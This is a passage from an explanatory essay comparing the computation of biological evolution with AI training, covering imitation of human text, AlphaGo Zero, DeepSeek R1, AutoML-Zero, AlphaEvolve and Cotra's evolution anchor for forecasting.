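Engineers can replace most of evolution's vast population with smaller populations, more reliable tests and stored designs. The rich environment is a stronger reason to doubt that engineered search would need far less computation than evolution, particularly if engineers rerun evolution itself. Environments that take little computation to simulate work well for games, mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. Nobody has shown that such an environment could produce general intelligence in creatures that start with neither human data nor a well-designed brain.

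## How much do AI developers save by imitating human data?

Natural selection had no intelligent creature to copy, whereas a language model learns from text by people whose brains had already evolved and who could draw on thousands of years of discoveries. Developers still need compute for pre-training on this text, but they don't have to repeat the search that produced those brains and discoveries.

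### A scored guess at every token

During pre-training, the model gives a probability to every possible next token in a text. The computer then scores the model on the token that actually came next:

error in bits = −log₂(probability of the actual next token)

If the model gave the actual next token a probability of one half, the error is 1 bit; if it gave that token a probability of one in 1,000, the error is about 10 bits. A 1,000-token article provides 1,000 scored guesses, whereas a sparse reward provides one score at the end of a long task.

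Developers don't have to list the skills that the model should learn. Learning to translate helps it predict a page that has the same sentence in English and French, and learning physics helps it predict a solved physics problem. Silver and Sutton (2025) point out in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that a single language model can write poetry, diagnose medical problems and summarise legal documents. Text also makes deceptive objectives less of a problem, because textbooks and worked solutions record many of the intermediate steps that people took.

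In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated how much of this text a model can keep. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its parameters can store about 0.07 bits per token. The total is about 10^12 bits, more than 150 times the capacity of the human genome. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or about 4 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so each stored bit takes at least 6 × 10^12 FLOP. By the earlier estimates, selection on human ancestors took at least 10^25 FLOP of brain activity per bit.

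This gap of up to 12 orders of magnitude does not measure how much developers save by imitating human data, because the genome's bits help to build a learner, while many of the model's bits record facts such as who starred in a film. The gap also includes some of the savings from gradients.

### Go with and without human games

AlphaGo and its successor, AlphaGo Zero, show what human examples contributed in the game of Go. To build AlphaGo, Silver, Huang and colleagues first trained a network to predict experts' moves, using 30 million positions from games between people on an online server (*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, 2016). The network learned to predict the expert's next move 57% of the time. The researchers chose imitation for this stage because it gives immediate feedback and high-quality gradients.

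A copy of the network then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself, and won more than 80% of its games against the network that had only imitated people. The imitation-only network, though weaker, worked better as a guide when AlphaGo searched through possible moves. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas self-play had taught the network to concentrate on a single best one. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, in 2016.

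In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described how AlphaGo Zero learned. It started with random moves and repeated three steps:

1. It played against itself. Before each move, it searched through 1,600 simulated continuations, using its network to decide which ones to explore and how good they looked.
2. It trained the network to predict the moves that the search had favoured, and who won.
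3. It used the improved network to guide the search in the next games.

AlphaGo Zero also learned by imitation, but it imitated its own search, which played better than the network alone. After 36 hours of training, it was stronger than the version that beat Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100–0.

The 100–0 result exaggerates the benefit of abandoning human data, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. When Silver and colleagues tested the design changes separately, two of them each added about 600 Elo points (a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games). A fairer comparison is between AlphaGo Zero and a network of the same design trained to predict human moves. The human-trained network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within 24 hours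 of training. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had the same algorithm and architecture but used human data and hand-designed features.

Learning without human examples took far more computation, although Silver and colleagues conclude that it takes "just a few more hours". AlphaGo Zero's three days of self-play required about 4.9 million games × 150 moves × 1,600 evaluations per move ≈ 1.2 × 10^12 evaluations of the network, including 4 × 10^11 in the first day. If the human-trained network learned from as many positions as AlphaGo Zero did in those three days (1.4 billion, counting repeats), its training took the equivalent of about 4 × 10^9 evaluations. Human games thus reduced the computation needed to reach that network's level by a factor of up to about 100. They didn't reduce the computation needed to get from there to AlphaGo Zero's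 final level, because no human games were played at that level.

### Learning from a stronger model

Every game of Go produces a winner, so even random play provides some feedback, but random attempts at most useful tasks provide less. Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, told Patel about the lab's Universe project, which tried to train agents to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. Agents that pressed keys at random almost never earned a reward, so they had almost nothing to learn from. Developers now train such agents successfully, but they start with a language model.

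*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, shows how much reinforcement learning depends on that start. It describes R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason without any human-written solutions to imitate. Its developers rewarded a pre-trained model for correct final answers and for following a standard format. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when it took the most common of 16 answers.

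For each question, R1-Zero produced 16 answers, and the training method, GRPO, compared them:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four of the 16 answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6, and the gradient update makes the right ones more likely. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same score, so the model can't learn from them. With a 15.6% chance of success on every question, all 16 answers would be wrong in only about 7% of groups. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts during training. If its chance of success had been one in a million, it would have found about five correct answers in total, and nearly all that computation would have done nothing to improve it.

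DeepSeek also compared imitation with search in smaller models. For imitation, it used distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. As *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) recounts, DeepSeek trained models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples selected from R1, the successor to R1-Zero. These models did better than those it had tried to train directly by reinforcement learning. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), the 32-billion-parameter distilled model outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini on some coding and mathematics tasks.

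Imitation worked less well than search in Go but better for DeepSeek's small models, probably because of how strong the teachers were relative to the learners. AlphaGo Zero could surpass human players through its own search, whereas DeepSeek's small models could not find on their own what the much larger R1 had found. Distillation took little computation only because DeepSeek had already trained R1.

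### Does the data carry evolution's bill?

The same objection applies to human text. If a language model needs the work of billions of human brains, perhaps its developers should add the computation in those brains to their own. Roughly 10^11 people have ever lived. At an average of 10^9 seconds each (about 32 years) and Cotra's 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, the total is:

10^11 × 10^9 × 10^15 = 10^35 FLOP

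This is six orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor of 10^41 FLOP. It also overstates the computation that produced the human data, since most people left no writing and spent most of their time on other things. If people took one second to write each of the 15 trillion tokens that Llama 3 was trained on, their brains did only about 10^28 FLOP while writing.

At the other extreme, we could charge for all of evolution, because it produced the authors. The choice largely determines the answer:

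| What the developer is charged for | FLOP | Largest possible discount |
|---|---|---|
| Brain activity while writing 15 trillion tokens | 10^28 | 13 orders of magnitude |
| Every human life | 10^35 | 6 orders of magnitude |
| All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | None |

A forecast of how much computation developers still have to do should include almost none for producing existing text, because nobody has to repeat the lives of the people who wrote it to train another model. Developers do have to spend resources on new data, however. Silver and Sutton think developers have used, or soon will use, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong model. If new data comes from a model's own trial and error, the forecast should include the computation for those trials.

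A broader claim about search is that designers could produce intelligence with far less computation than natural selection needed, even if no intelligent creature had existed to copy. Language models are weak evidence for that claim, because such designers would have no human text to train on. Adding 10^35 FLOP to a model's total for the text doesn't solve the problem, since the writers' brains also came from evolution. But if we add all 10^41, any machine that people build will count as less efficient than evolution by definition, however little computation it uses. Systems that learn without human examples, such as AlphaGo Zero, are better evidence, though even they have human designers.

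### Culture let learning outlive the learner

People learned from one another's discoveries long before language models existed. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that in most species, everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. The young of some species learn a little by watching others, but humans pass on much more through speech, teaching and writing.

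Pope roughly estimates that culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution, even if only one in 10,000 of a brain's learning updates survives in the culture. If a brain makes two updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one update to the genome.

The fraction of brain updates that survives is a guess, and the two kinds of update may not be equally informative. If selection gained 600 bits per generation, as in the example based on Hledík and colleagues, and each surviving brain update were worth one bit, culture would be only about 200 times as fast as selection. But Pope counts the updates in a single brain, and millions of people learn at once.

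Culture can also preserve skills that no individual could work out alone. In the interview *Richard Sutton*, Patel cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on Arctic seal hunting, where a hunter has to make the bait, find the seal and process the meat safely. Young hunters learn the whole procedure by imitating their elders, and small changes accumulate over generations.

The 10^35 FLOP performed by human brains therefore includes all the computation that went into producing human culture, from seal hunting to calculus. By Cotra's figures, this was only a millionth of the computation in evolution. A language model acquires much of that culture at once, although it misses whatever people never recorded.

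### Is pre-training a crude form of evolution?

Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, calls pre-training "our crappy evolution". A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes. It could never learn that quickly by twitching its muscles at random, but evolution has already given its brain a good starting point. Artificial networks need one too, and since nobody is going to rerun evolution, developers provide it by pre-training on internet documents.

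In the later interview, Patel objected that evolution mainly supplies an algorithm for acquiring knowledge, rather than the knowledge itself. A language model's parameters, by contrast, are the finished network. Karpathy replied that during pre-training a model picks up facts but also develops general procedures, including the ability to learn from examples in its prompt. He suspects that the facts may get in the way, and would like to remove many of them and keep the procedures.

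Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, thinks imitation is the wrong place to start. In the interview with Patel, he argued that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen in the world, and that it never tries something to see the consequences. He also argued that it has no goal, so nothing makes one response better than another, and that without a right answer its training cannot count as prior knowledge. He added that animals such as squirrels learn by prediction and by trial and error, without being shown the correct action.

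Patel answered that imitation gives a model sensible first attempts, which lets reinforcement learning reward the successful ones. Later, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel described imitation as reinforcement learning with one-token episodes, and compared human data to fossil fuels, which have been useful even though they will run out. Sutton accepts that researchers could in principle start with human knowledge and then move to experience. In practice, Sutton says, they become attached to that knowledge, and methods that rely on experience and computation overtake theirs.

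AlphaGo Zero's victory over its predecessors fits that pattern. Karpathy doubts that the result carries over to other domains, because Go is a simple, closed environment. R1-Zero also counts against Sutton's view that imitation is a bad start, at least in mathematics, because pre-training on human text let the model earn rewards often enough to learn from them. Sutton treats mathematics as a special case, closer to planning than to learning how the physical world behaves.

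Sutton told Patel that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to human intelligence, and that language is a thin layer on top. If so, human text mostly conveys that layer, and developers may still have to find the rest by other means. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports Sutton's estimate that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. But language models may not need all of a squirrel's abilities to transform the economy, and video and robot data can supply some of what text leaves out.

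### Does imitation limit a model to human ability?

A model that copied people perfectly would also copy their mistakes. Silver and Sutton note that a system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago by Newton's laws. People moved beyond those ideas by testing them against the world. Silver and Sutton expect AI systems to do the same in what they call the era of experience, in which agents learn mainly from the results of their own actions. Human judges can also limit an agent, since it cannot discover a better strategy that they fail to recognise.

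A model trained only to imitate people can still surpass any one author. It can combine what a chemist and a lawyer know. When a paper reports the result of a year-long experiment, training also scores the model on predicting that result without running the experiment. But a model that always writes what people would probably have written will rarely produce a result that no one has found.

Developers therefore add search. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves theorems in a formal language, began with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians. It then used reinforcement learning to generate 100 million more, about a thousand for every human proof, while a computer checked its work. It became the first program to earn a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

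Researchers disagree about how far such training takes language models beyond what they learned from people. The usual test gives a model k attempts at each problem and counts it as solved if any attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving the problem is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 300 attempts. Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that with enough attempts, models without reinforcement learning catch up with those that had it. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that starting the answer with a short opening such as "Alright" can recover much of the gain from reinforcement learning. On this view, reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to give solutions it could already find. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize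 Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes this limit to problems on which every attempt fails, leaving no success to reinforce, and argues that training on problems in a suitable order can overcome it.

Others have found larger gains. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites a study in which a model trained for longer solved problems that the original model had failed to solve in many attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning makes a model better at simple steps until it can combine them into solutions it did not produce before.

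Improving a model's success rate on each step can greatly raise its chance of completing a long argument. Suppose that a proof needs 100 steps, and a model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in 10^30 attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 99%, the model will complete the proof 37% of the time. The original model could in principle have found the proof, but no developer could have run enough attempts.

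By late 2026, AI systems had proved famous mathematical conjectures open for decades and had found new results in cryptography. Those results could not have been in their training data, so learning from human text does not confine a system to what people already know. But the leading models combine pre-training with reinforcement learning and long searches during use, so their success does not show what imitation alone could achieve.

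Going beyond human data may be harder where a computer cannot check the answer. Silver and Sutton suggest rewards that come from the world rather than from a judge's opinion, such as a patient's resting heart rate or a student's exam results, but these can take months to arrive.

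## How much do AI developers save through human insight and neuroscience?

Text gives a model the results of human thinking. Developers also put their own ideas into a network's design before training it, and a good idea can rule out most possible networks without anyone testing them.

A layer that turns an image of 100 × 100 pixels into a grid of the same size has 10,000 × 10,000, or 100 million, adjustable connections if every output connects to every pixel. An edge looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture. A designer who knows this can connect each output to a patch of 5 × 5 pixels and use the same 25 connection strengths for every patch. The layer then has 25 parameters, and processing an image takes 250,000 multiplications instead of 100 million.

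Even if each parameter could only be on or off, the first design would allow 2^100,000,000 different layers, while the second would allow 2^25, or about 34 million. Choosing the second design rules out nearly all the options, which helps only if some good ones are left.

### From the visual cortex to convolutional networks

The design of convolutional networks, which are built from such layers, draws on neuroscience. In papers from 1959 and 1962, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described recordings from single neurons in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats. Some neurons, called simple cells, responded to an edge at a particular angle in one small part of the view. Others, called complex cells, responded to an edge at that angle anywhere in a larger area. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that each complex cell combines signals from several simple cells.

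Kunihiko Fukushima built this arrangement into an artificial network, the neocognitron, in 1980. One layer detected features at each position, the next tolerated small shifts, and the pattern repeated. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a similar network with backpropagation to read handwritten postcodes. It had about 65,000 connections but fewer than 10,000 separate parameters, because many connections shared the same strength.

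Engineers added the exact weight sharing in convolutional networks themselves. As far as anyone knows, neurons that respond to different parts of a scene can't copy each other's synapses. Backpropagation didn't come from Hubel and Wiesel's cat experiments either. Some of the resemblance to the brain also emerged without anyone designing it. When researchers trained a large convolutional network on photographs in 2012, its first layer learned edge detectors much like the simple cells in the visual cortex.

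### Who copied whom in reward learning?

Reinforcement learning took its central idea from psychology. In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that animals learn from surprise, in proportion to the gap between the reward they expect and the reward they get. Sutton and Andrew Barto extended this idea to predictions that unfold over time, and in 1988 Sutton published a general version, temporal-difference learning. The learner estimates the future reward, V, from each situation, and corrects its estimates using this error:

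δ = r + γV(next situation) − V(current situation)

Here r is the reward that has just arrived, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a light always comes on one second before a drop of juice, which counts as a reward of 1. At first the learner predicts no reward, so the error is 1 when the juice arrives. After training, the error is 0 when the juice arrives and about 1 when the light comes on, because nothing predicted the light. If the juice doesn't come after the light, the error is −1 at the time it was due.

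Wolfram Schultz found the same pattern in monkeys. Their dopamine neurons fired at first when unexpected juice arrived, and later when a signal predicted it. The neurons stopped firing when the expected juice did not come. In 1997, Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague explained this firing as a temporal-difference error. The temporal-difference algorithm was already about a decade old by then, so it had not been copied from dopamine neurons.

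Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes DeepMind's 2013 Atari-playing system as partly echoing dopamine-based learning and hippocampal replay, in which the brain rehearses past experience. The dates suggest that neuroscience contributed less than this description implies. Long-Ji Lin had made artificial learners reuse stored experiences by 1992, two years before Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton published their well-known evidence of replay in sleeping rats. In this case, neuroscience mostly gave developers more confidence in methods they already had. That may have kept them from giving up too early, but they still had to find the algorithm themselves.

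### Writing a learning algorithm instead of evolving one

Natural selection had to discover the brain's learning algorithm by trying out genomes. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, argues that people will write AI's learning algorithm themselves. He compares the algorithm's code to the genome and a training run to one lifetime. Developers may still use an automatic search to choose some settings, such as the size of each training step, but people would design most of the algorithm and be able to read it. By his count, one 2019 search for better transformer designs contributed only 385 bits of information.

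If people can write an algorithm as good as the brain's, they could save up to 17 orders of magnitude of computation, the gap between Cotra's figures for evolution and for one human lifetime, minus whatever their own research uses. Byrnes accepts that evolving an intelligent system from scratch could be faster if writing the algorithm would take people hundreds of years, but thinks they may well succeed within decades.

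In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argues that each further improvement should take engineers less effort than it takes natural selection, because engineers can reach designs that evolution almost never finds. The freely rotating wheel, for example, evolved only a handful of times, including in a molecule that makes fuel for cells. However, evolution has a head start of hundreds of millions of years.

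The curves can also have different shapes, so a step that was hard for evolution may be easy for engineers. Yudkowsky still expects some connection between them. Natural selection took far longer to produce *Homo erectus* than to get from there to modern humans, so he would be astonished if engineers who had built a mind like that of *Homo erectus* needed as long again to reach human level.

Engineers have not followed that route. Language models learned to prove theorems before any robot could move through trees like a squirrel. Yudkowsky allows for such cases, noting that chess programs beat people by methods that don't carry over to other human abilities. But these cases make it risky to assume the same savings for every ability. It is also uncertain whether the engineers' curve is lower everywhere, since living cells repair and copy themselves far better than any machine does.

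### What does it take to rediscover gradient descent?

We can estimate how much computation an insight saves by removing it and measuring how much a machine needs to find it again. Real, Liang and colleagues tried this with machine learning in *AutoML-Zero* (2020). They evolved short programs from 65 operations typically learned by the end of high school, such as addition, sine and matrix multiplication. They left out calculus, so any program that used gradients had to evolve the steps for calculating them.

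In the main experiments, every program started empty. The search then repeated these steps:

1. It removed the oldest program from the population.
2. It picked ten programs at random and copied the most accurate one.
3. It usually changed the copy at random, by adding or deleting an instruction, altering part of one, or scrambling a whole section.

It scored each program by letting the program learn from examples and then testing it on new ones, mostly small images that belonged to one of two classes. Each main experiment ran on 10,000 processor cores for five days. Real and colleagues say a single experiment tested a trillion programs.

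The search found gradient descent and several refinements that took researchers decades to develop, such as averaging a network's parameters over the course of training. The best program classified 84.1% of full-sized images correctly, compared with 82.2% for a simple hand-designed neural network and 77.7% for a linear method. Real and Liang (2020) added in a blog post, also called *AutoML-Zero*, that the search had not yet produced any fundamentally new algorithm.

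Even for fitting a straight-line relationship, only about one random program in 10^7 matched the standard method, and for a slightly harder task as few as one in 10^12 did. Evolutionary search could be tens of thousands of times faster than random search because it could build on partly successful programs.

People had also left the search several hints:

- They divided every program into three parts, for setting up, predicting and learning, and fed it one example at a time.
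- They supplied operations on whole lists and grids of numbers, which suit neural networks.
- In a separate experiment that found full backpropagation through two layers, they allowed only the operations the answer needed, fixed the length of each part, and used another neural network to generate the correct answers.

The researchers also improved the search method. In a smaller test, none of 30 runs of the basic version beat a plain neural network, but about half did after four improvements. One of these was to recognise programs that behaved identically and avoid testing them again.

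The program that performs backpropagation has 14 instructions. Someone who knows the method can write them down and train the network once, so by this measure knowing it reduces the number of trials by up to 12 orders of magnitude. That estimate may be too low, because the search had so many hints, or too high, because a better search might need to try fewer programs.

The total computation depends on how much is needed to test each program. If each core did 10^10 FLOP/s, the experiment took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, or 4 × 10^7 per program. But if testing a program took a human lifetime of learning, at 10^24 FLOP, testing a trillion programs would take 10^36 FLOP. Engineers can avoid most of that by testing ideas on small problems first, if what works on small problems also works on large ones.

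### Replacing random mutations with informed guesses

Suppose an improvement needs three edits at once, and a random change gets each one right one time in 1,000. Random changes will get all three right once in a billion attempts, on average. If a language model that has learned from millions of programs gets each edit right one time in ten, it would need about 1,000 attempts.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that searches this way. The system keeps a population of programs and shows a language model some of the better ones with their scores. The model proposes changes, an automatic test scores the results, and promising programs go back into the population. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) likens the model to a source of mutations and the test to a fitness function.

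AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method known for the previous 56 years. It also sped up an important part of the training code for Google's Gemini models by 23% on average, which cut total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve did that work in days instead of the months engineers would have needed.

AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, typically needed millions of proposals from small language models, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands from larger ones. Results got worse when Novikov and colleagues replaced AlphaEvolve's mix of models with a single small one, and also when they started the system from the same initial program every time instead of letting it build on earlier successes. AlphaEvolve therefore benefits from both informed guesses and selection.

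Fewer proposals do not always mean less computation. A model with 10^11 parameters needs about 2 × 10^14 FLOP to write 1,000 tokens, five million times as much as it took to test one of the tiny AutoML-Zero programs. Informed guesses are most valuable when each test takes a lot of computation, as in AlphaEvolve, which can use around 100 hours of computing time to test a single program.

The search still depends on human insight, because a user has to supply the starting program and an automatic test, which can be difficult. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

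Machines have also found new learning rules. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that determined how other networks learned to play games. The researchers used gradients to improve the rule it gave them. The learners came to predict useful things that nobody had specified, such as upcoming large rewards. A 2026 set of *Paper Notes* on the paper gives the rule's typical Atari score as 13.86, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. That score was higher than those of earlier rules designed by people. The rule also worked in games that were not used to discover it, and a version developed on a wider range of games did even better.

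Later projects have extended the approach. In *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs*, AlphaEvolve found learning methods for games with hidden information that outperformed the best existing ones. *CodeEvolve* (2025), a similar open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems, so the approach does not depend on one company's models.

### The search inside researchers' heads

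Researchers reject many ideas before they run any code, and their brains do computation too. As an illustration, suppose that 10^5 people have each spent ten working years on AI, at 7 × 10^6 seconds (about 1,900 hours) per year. At Cotra's rate of 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, the total is:

10^5 × 10 × 7 × 10^6 × 10^15 = 7 × 10^27 FLOP

That is about 7,000 times Cotra's figure for one human lifetime, but 13 orders of magnitude less than the evolution anchor. The number of researchers is a round guess, but even if ten times as many people worked three times as long, the total would be 2 × 10^29 FLOP, still almost 12 orders of magnitude below the anchor.

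The estimate leaves out computer experiments and the earlier mathematicians, engineers and biologists whose work AI researchers used. It also counts every working hour as time spent searching for better algorithms, though researchers spent much of that time on emails and ideas that failed. Neither problem is likely to close a gap of 12 or 13 orders of magnitude. But the search relies on brains that had already evolved, so the caveat about human text applies here too.

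### Does built-in knowledge lose in the end?

Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) is the best-known argument against relying on human insight. In chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, researchers built what they knew about the subject into their programs. This helped at first, but progress stalled, and general methods of search and learning overtook these programs as computers became faster. Asterisk reports that by about 2020 many AI researchers had accepted this lesson, and that the transformer owes little to the brain.

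Convolutional networks have a human insight built in, which is that an edge looks the same wherever it appears in an image. In 2020, researchers at Google trained a transformer on images cut into patches, and it had to learn how the patches were related. It did worse than convolutional networks of similar size after training on about 1.3 million images, but better after training on 300 million. The built-in insight had been a substitute for data, and became less valuable once data was plentiful, though redesigned convolutional networks caught up in 2022.

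If this pattern is general, knowledge about a particular subject saves computation mainly while computation is scarce. Developers later choose to use more computation on methods that can learn that knowledge and more, so part of the saving is temporary.

But general methods such as backpropagation, the transformer and self-play were themselves human insights, and Sutton himself developed another, temporal-difference learning. More computation alone would not have produced these methods quickly. In the AutoML-Zero experiments, random search could not find even a small neural network. Sutton's examples are a strong argument against building in chess strategy but a much weaker one against building in knowledge of how to learn.

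Oh and colleagues suggest that automated methods may eventually lead the design of reinforcement learning algorithms. But their own search used gradients, so it started from one of the most valuable insights people had already found.

### What developers have not copied from the brain

Asterisk's essay divides learning systems into the architecture, the learning rule, and the training signals that determine what the system should learn. It argues that AI researchers have largely mastered the first two but barely explored the third. Most of a language model's training uses one simple signal, the error in predicting the next token. Animals evolved many more, including rewards for play, exploration and social contact, so they can start learning useful skills long before those skills affect survival.

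The essay builds on Byrnes's theory that the brain has two main parts. The learning part, which includes the cortex, starts out with little knowledge. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly fixed at birth and supplies the training signals. Byrnes proposes that some circuits in the learning part learn to predict what the steering part will do. This could explain how something as abstract as a colleague's disapproval can come to trigger a simple inborn reaction.

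Several findings fit the theory:

- A disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, which suggests that evolution put much of its design work there.
- Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send different signals to different parts of the brain's learning centre.
- In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the song of an older tutor. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress these corrections.

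According to the essay, the theory is far from confirmed in its details, and testing it would probably take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years. If the theory is right, the few hundred lines of code that define a language model and its training leave out much of what evolution discovered. Developers would have to identify those signals by studying the brain, invent substitutes or search for them, and any of these would reduce the saving implied by Byrnes's other argument.

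Such signals are evidently not necessary for proving theorems or writing software, since language models do both without them. But people learn language from far less text. By rough estimates, a child hears about 100 million words by the early teens, while Llama 3 trained on 150,000 times as many tokens. Children also see, touch and move, and nobody knows how much of the gap comes from this richer experience rather than from brain mechanisms that developers have yet to copy.

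## How large a discount have forecasters applied?

Published discounts on evolution's computation range from zero to 25 orders of magnitude, and none of the forecasters had a way to measure the discount. Some subtracted orders of magnitude from the total. Others kept the total unchanged but treated it as unlikely to be the right guide, which changes a forecast much less.

### Shulman and Bostrom: 5, 10 or 25 orders

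Shulman and Bostrom wrote in 2012 that, for all they knew, avoiding natural selection's inefficiencies could save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude of computation. This saving would lower their estimate of the computation needed to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, which was 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s, or 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP in total.

The lower end of the range does not follow from their own inputs. They put the simplest models of a neuron at about 1,000 FLOP/s, and say that models of whole groups of neurons could take 100 to 1,000 times less. The least demanding simulation therefore needs about 1 FLOP/s per neuron, run a billion times faster than life:

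10^25 neurons × 1 FLOP/s × 10^9 = 10^34 FLOP/s

To get 10^31, each neuron would have to do one operation every 17 minutes. Their remark that a century of hardware progress would not be enough also fits 10^34 better. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were gaining an order of magnitude every 6.7 years. At that pace, a supercomputer would reach about 10^31 FLOP/s after a century.

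With the lower end corrected, their totals start at 3 × 10^41 FLOP, three times Cotra's figure. The three possible savings would leave:

| Saving | From the lowest total | From the highest total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 orders | 3 × 10^36 FLOP | 3 × 10^46 FLOP |
| 10 orders | 3 × 10^31 FLOP | 3 × 10^41 FLOP |
| 25 orders | 3 × 10^16 FLOP | 3 × 10^26 FLOP |

One of these results, 3 × 10^16 FLOP, is absurdly low. At Cotra's rate of 10^15 FLOP/s, a human brain does that much computation in 30 seconds, and nobody expects to produce human intelligence with so little. A saving of 25 orders of magnitude makes sense only when applied to the top of the range, where the simulation includes the detailed electrical behaviour of every neuron. Much of that saving would come from using simpler neurons rather than from searching more efficiently.

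Shulman and Bostrom said that the case for rerunning evolution on computers depends on savings on this scale, and that it might require as many as thirty orders of magnitude. They did not claim that such savings were likely.

### Cotra's median of zero

Cotra considered natural selection wasteful, but her median discount in 2020 was zero. She first turned the 10^41 FLOP into a range, to allow for uncertainty about its inputs and about how artificial networks compare with brains. She then multiplied this range by a second distribution for the discount, since engineers might do better or worse than evolution. The second distribution had a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude and a longer tail towards lower requirements. A normal distribution with the same median and standard deviation would give about a 16% chance of a discount larger than five orders of magnitude and a 2% chance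 of one larger than ten. The longer tail makes very large discounts somewhat more likely than that.

She was less neutral about the lifetime anchor, which starts from the 10^24 FLOP of one human lifetime. She raised its median by three orders of magnitude, to 10^27 FLOP, partly because AI systems were already training on far more experience than a person gets in a lifetime. That median is 14 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor.

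She could have moved the evolution anchor down in the same way, but she left it unchanged, partly because she treated the likely savings as offsetting what her total left out. She had also spent the least time on this hypothesis. Another of her hypotheses, based on training a very large neural network on tasks that last months or years, already came out fairly close to the evolution anchor. A discount of several orders of magnitude would have put evolution below that one, which seemed odd for a hypothesis meant to describe a world where engineers' algorithms work worse than expected.

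Cotra put the chance that 2020 methods would need more computation than the evolution anchor at about 10%. She thought 25% was defensible but could not see how anyone would defend 50%. Her reasons included natural selection's oversized populations and noisy tests, as well as the example of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. Training AlphaStar took about 10^23 FLOP, which the nervous systems of all evolving animals together performed in well under a second. If engineers were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first animals with neurons, which were probably tiny and jellyfish-like.

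The comparison supports some discount but is weak evidence of how large it should be. AlphaStar began by imitating recorded human games, so human players had done part of the search. It also had to learn only one game, whereas even a jellyfish has to feed, move and reproduce.

She described two ways the requirement could still exceed 10^41. There might be astronomically many bad local optima for every good design, so any training method engineers tried would get stuck. Or the methods might work, but only with a model many orders of magnitude larger than the brain, or with far more training experience than current trends suggest.

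### What the weights do

Cotra then combined her six hypotheses into one forecast by giving each a probability. Three assume a neural network that does about ten times as much computation per second as a brain. They differ in how much experience it takes to tell whether the network did well: seconds, hours to days, or months to years. A fourth, the genome anchor, assumes the amount of training data depends on the size of the human genome.

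In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, an AI researcher, adjusted the model and cut the weight on evolution from 10% to 3%. Ahuja and Schmidt say he did this because evolutionary algorithms are inefficient.

| Hypothesis | Cotra | Hobbhahn's best guess |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 5% | 10% |
| Neural network, seconds | 20% | 24% |
| Genome | 10% | 1% |
| Neural network, hours to days | 30% | 35% |
| Neural network, months to years | 15% | 17% |
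| Evolution | 10% | 3% |
| More than any of these | 10% | 10% |

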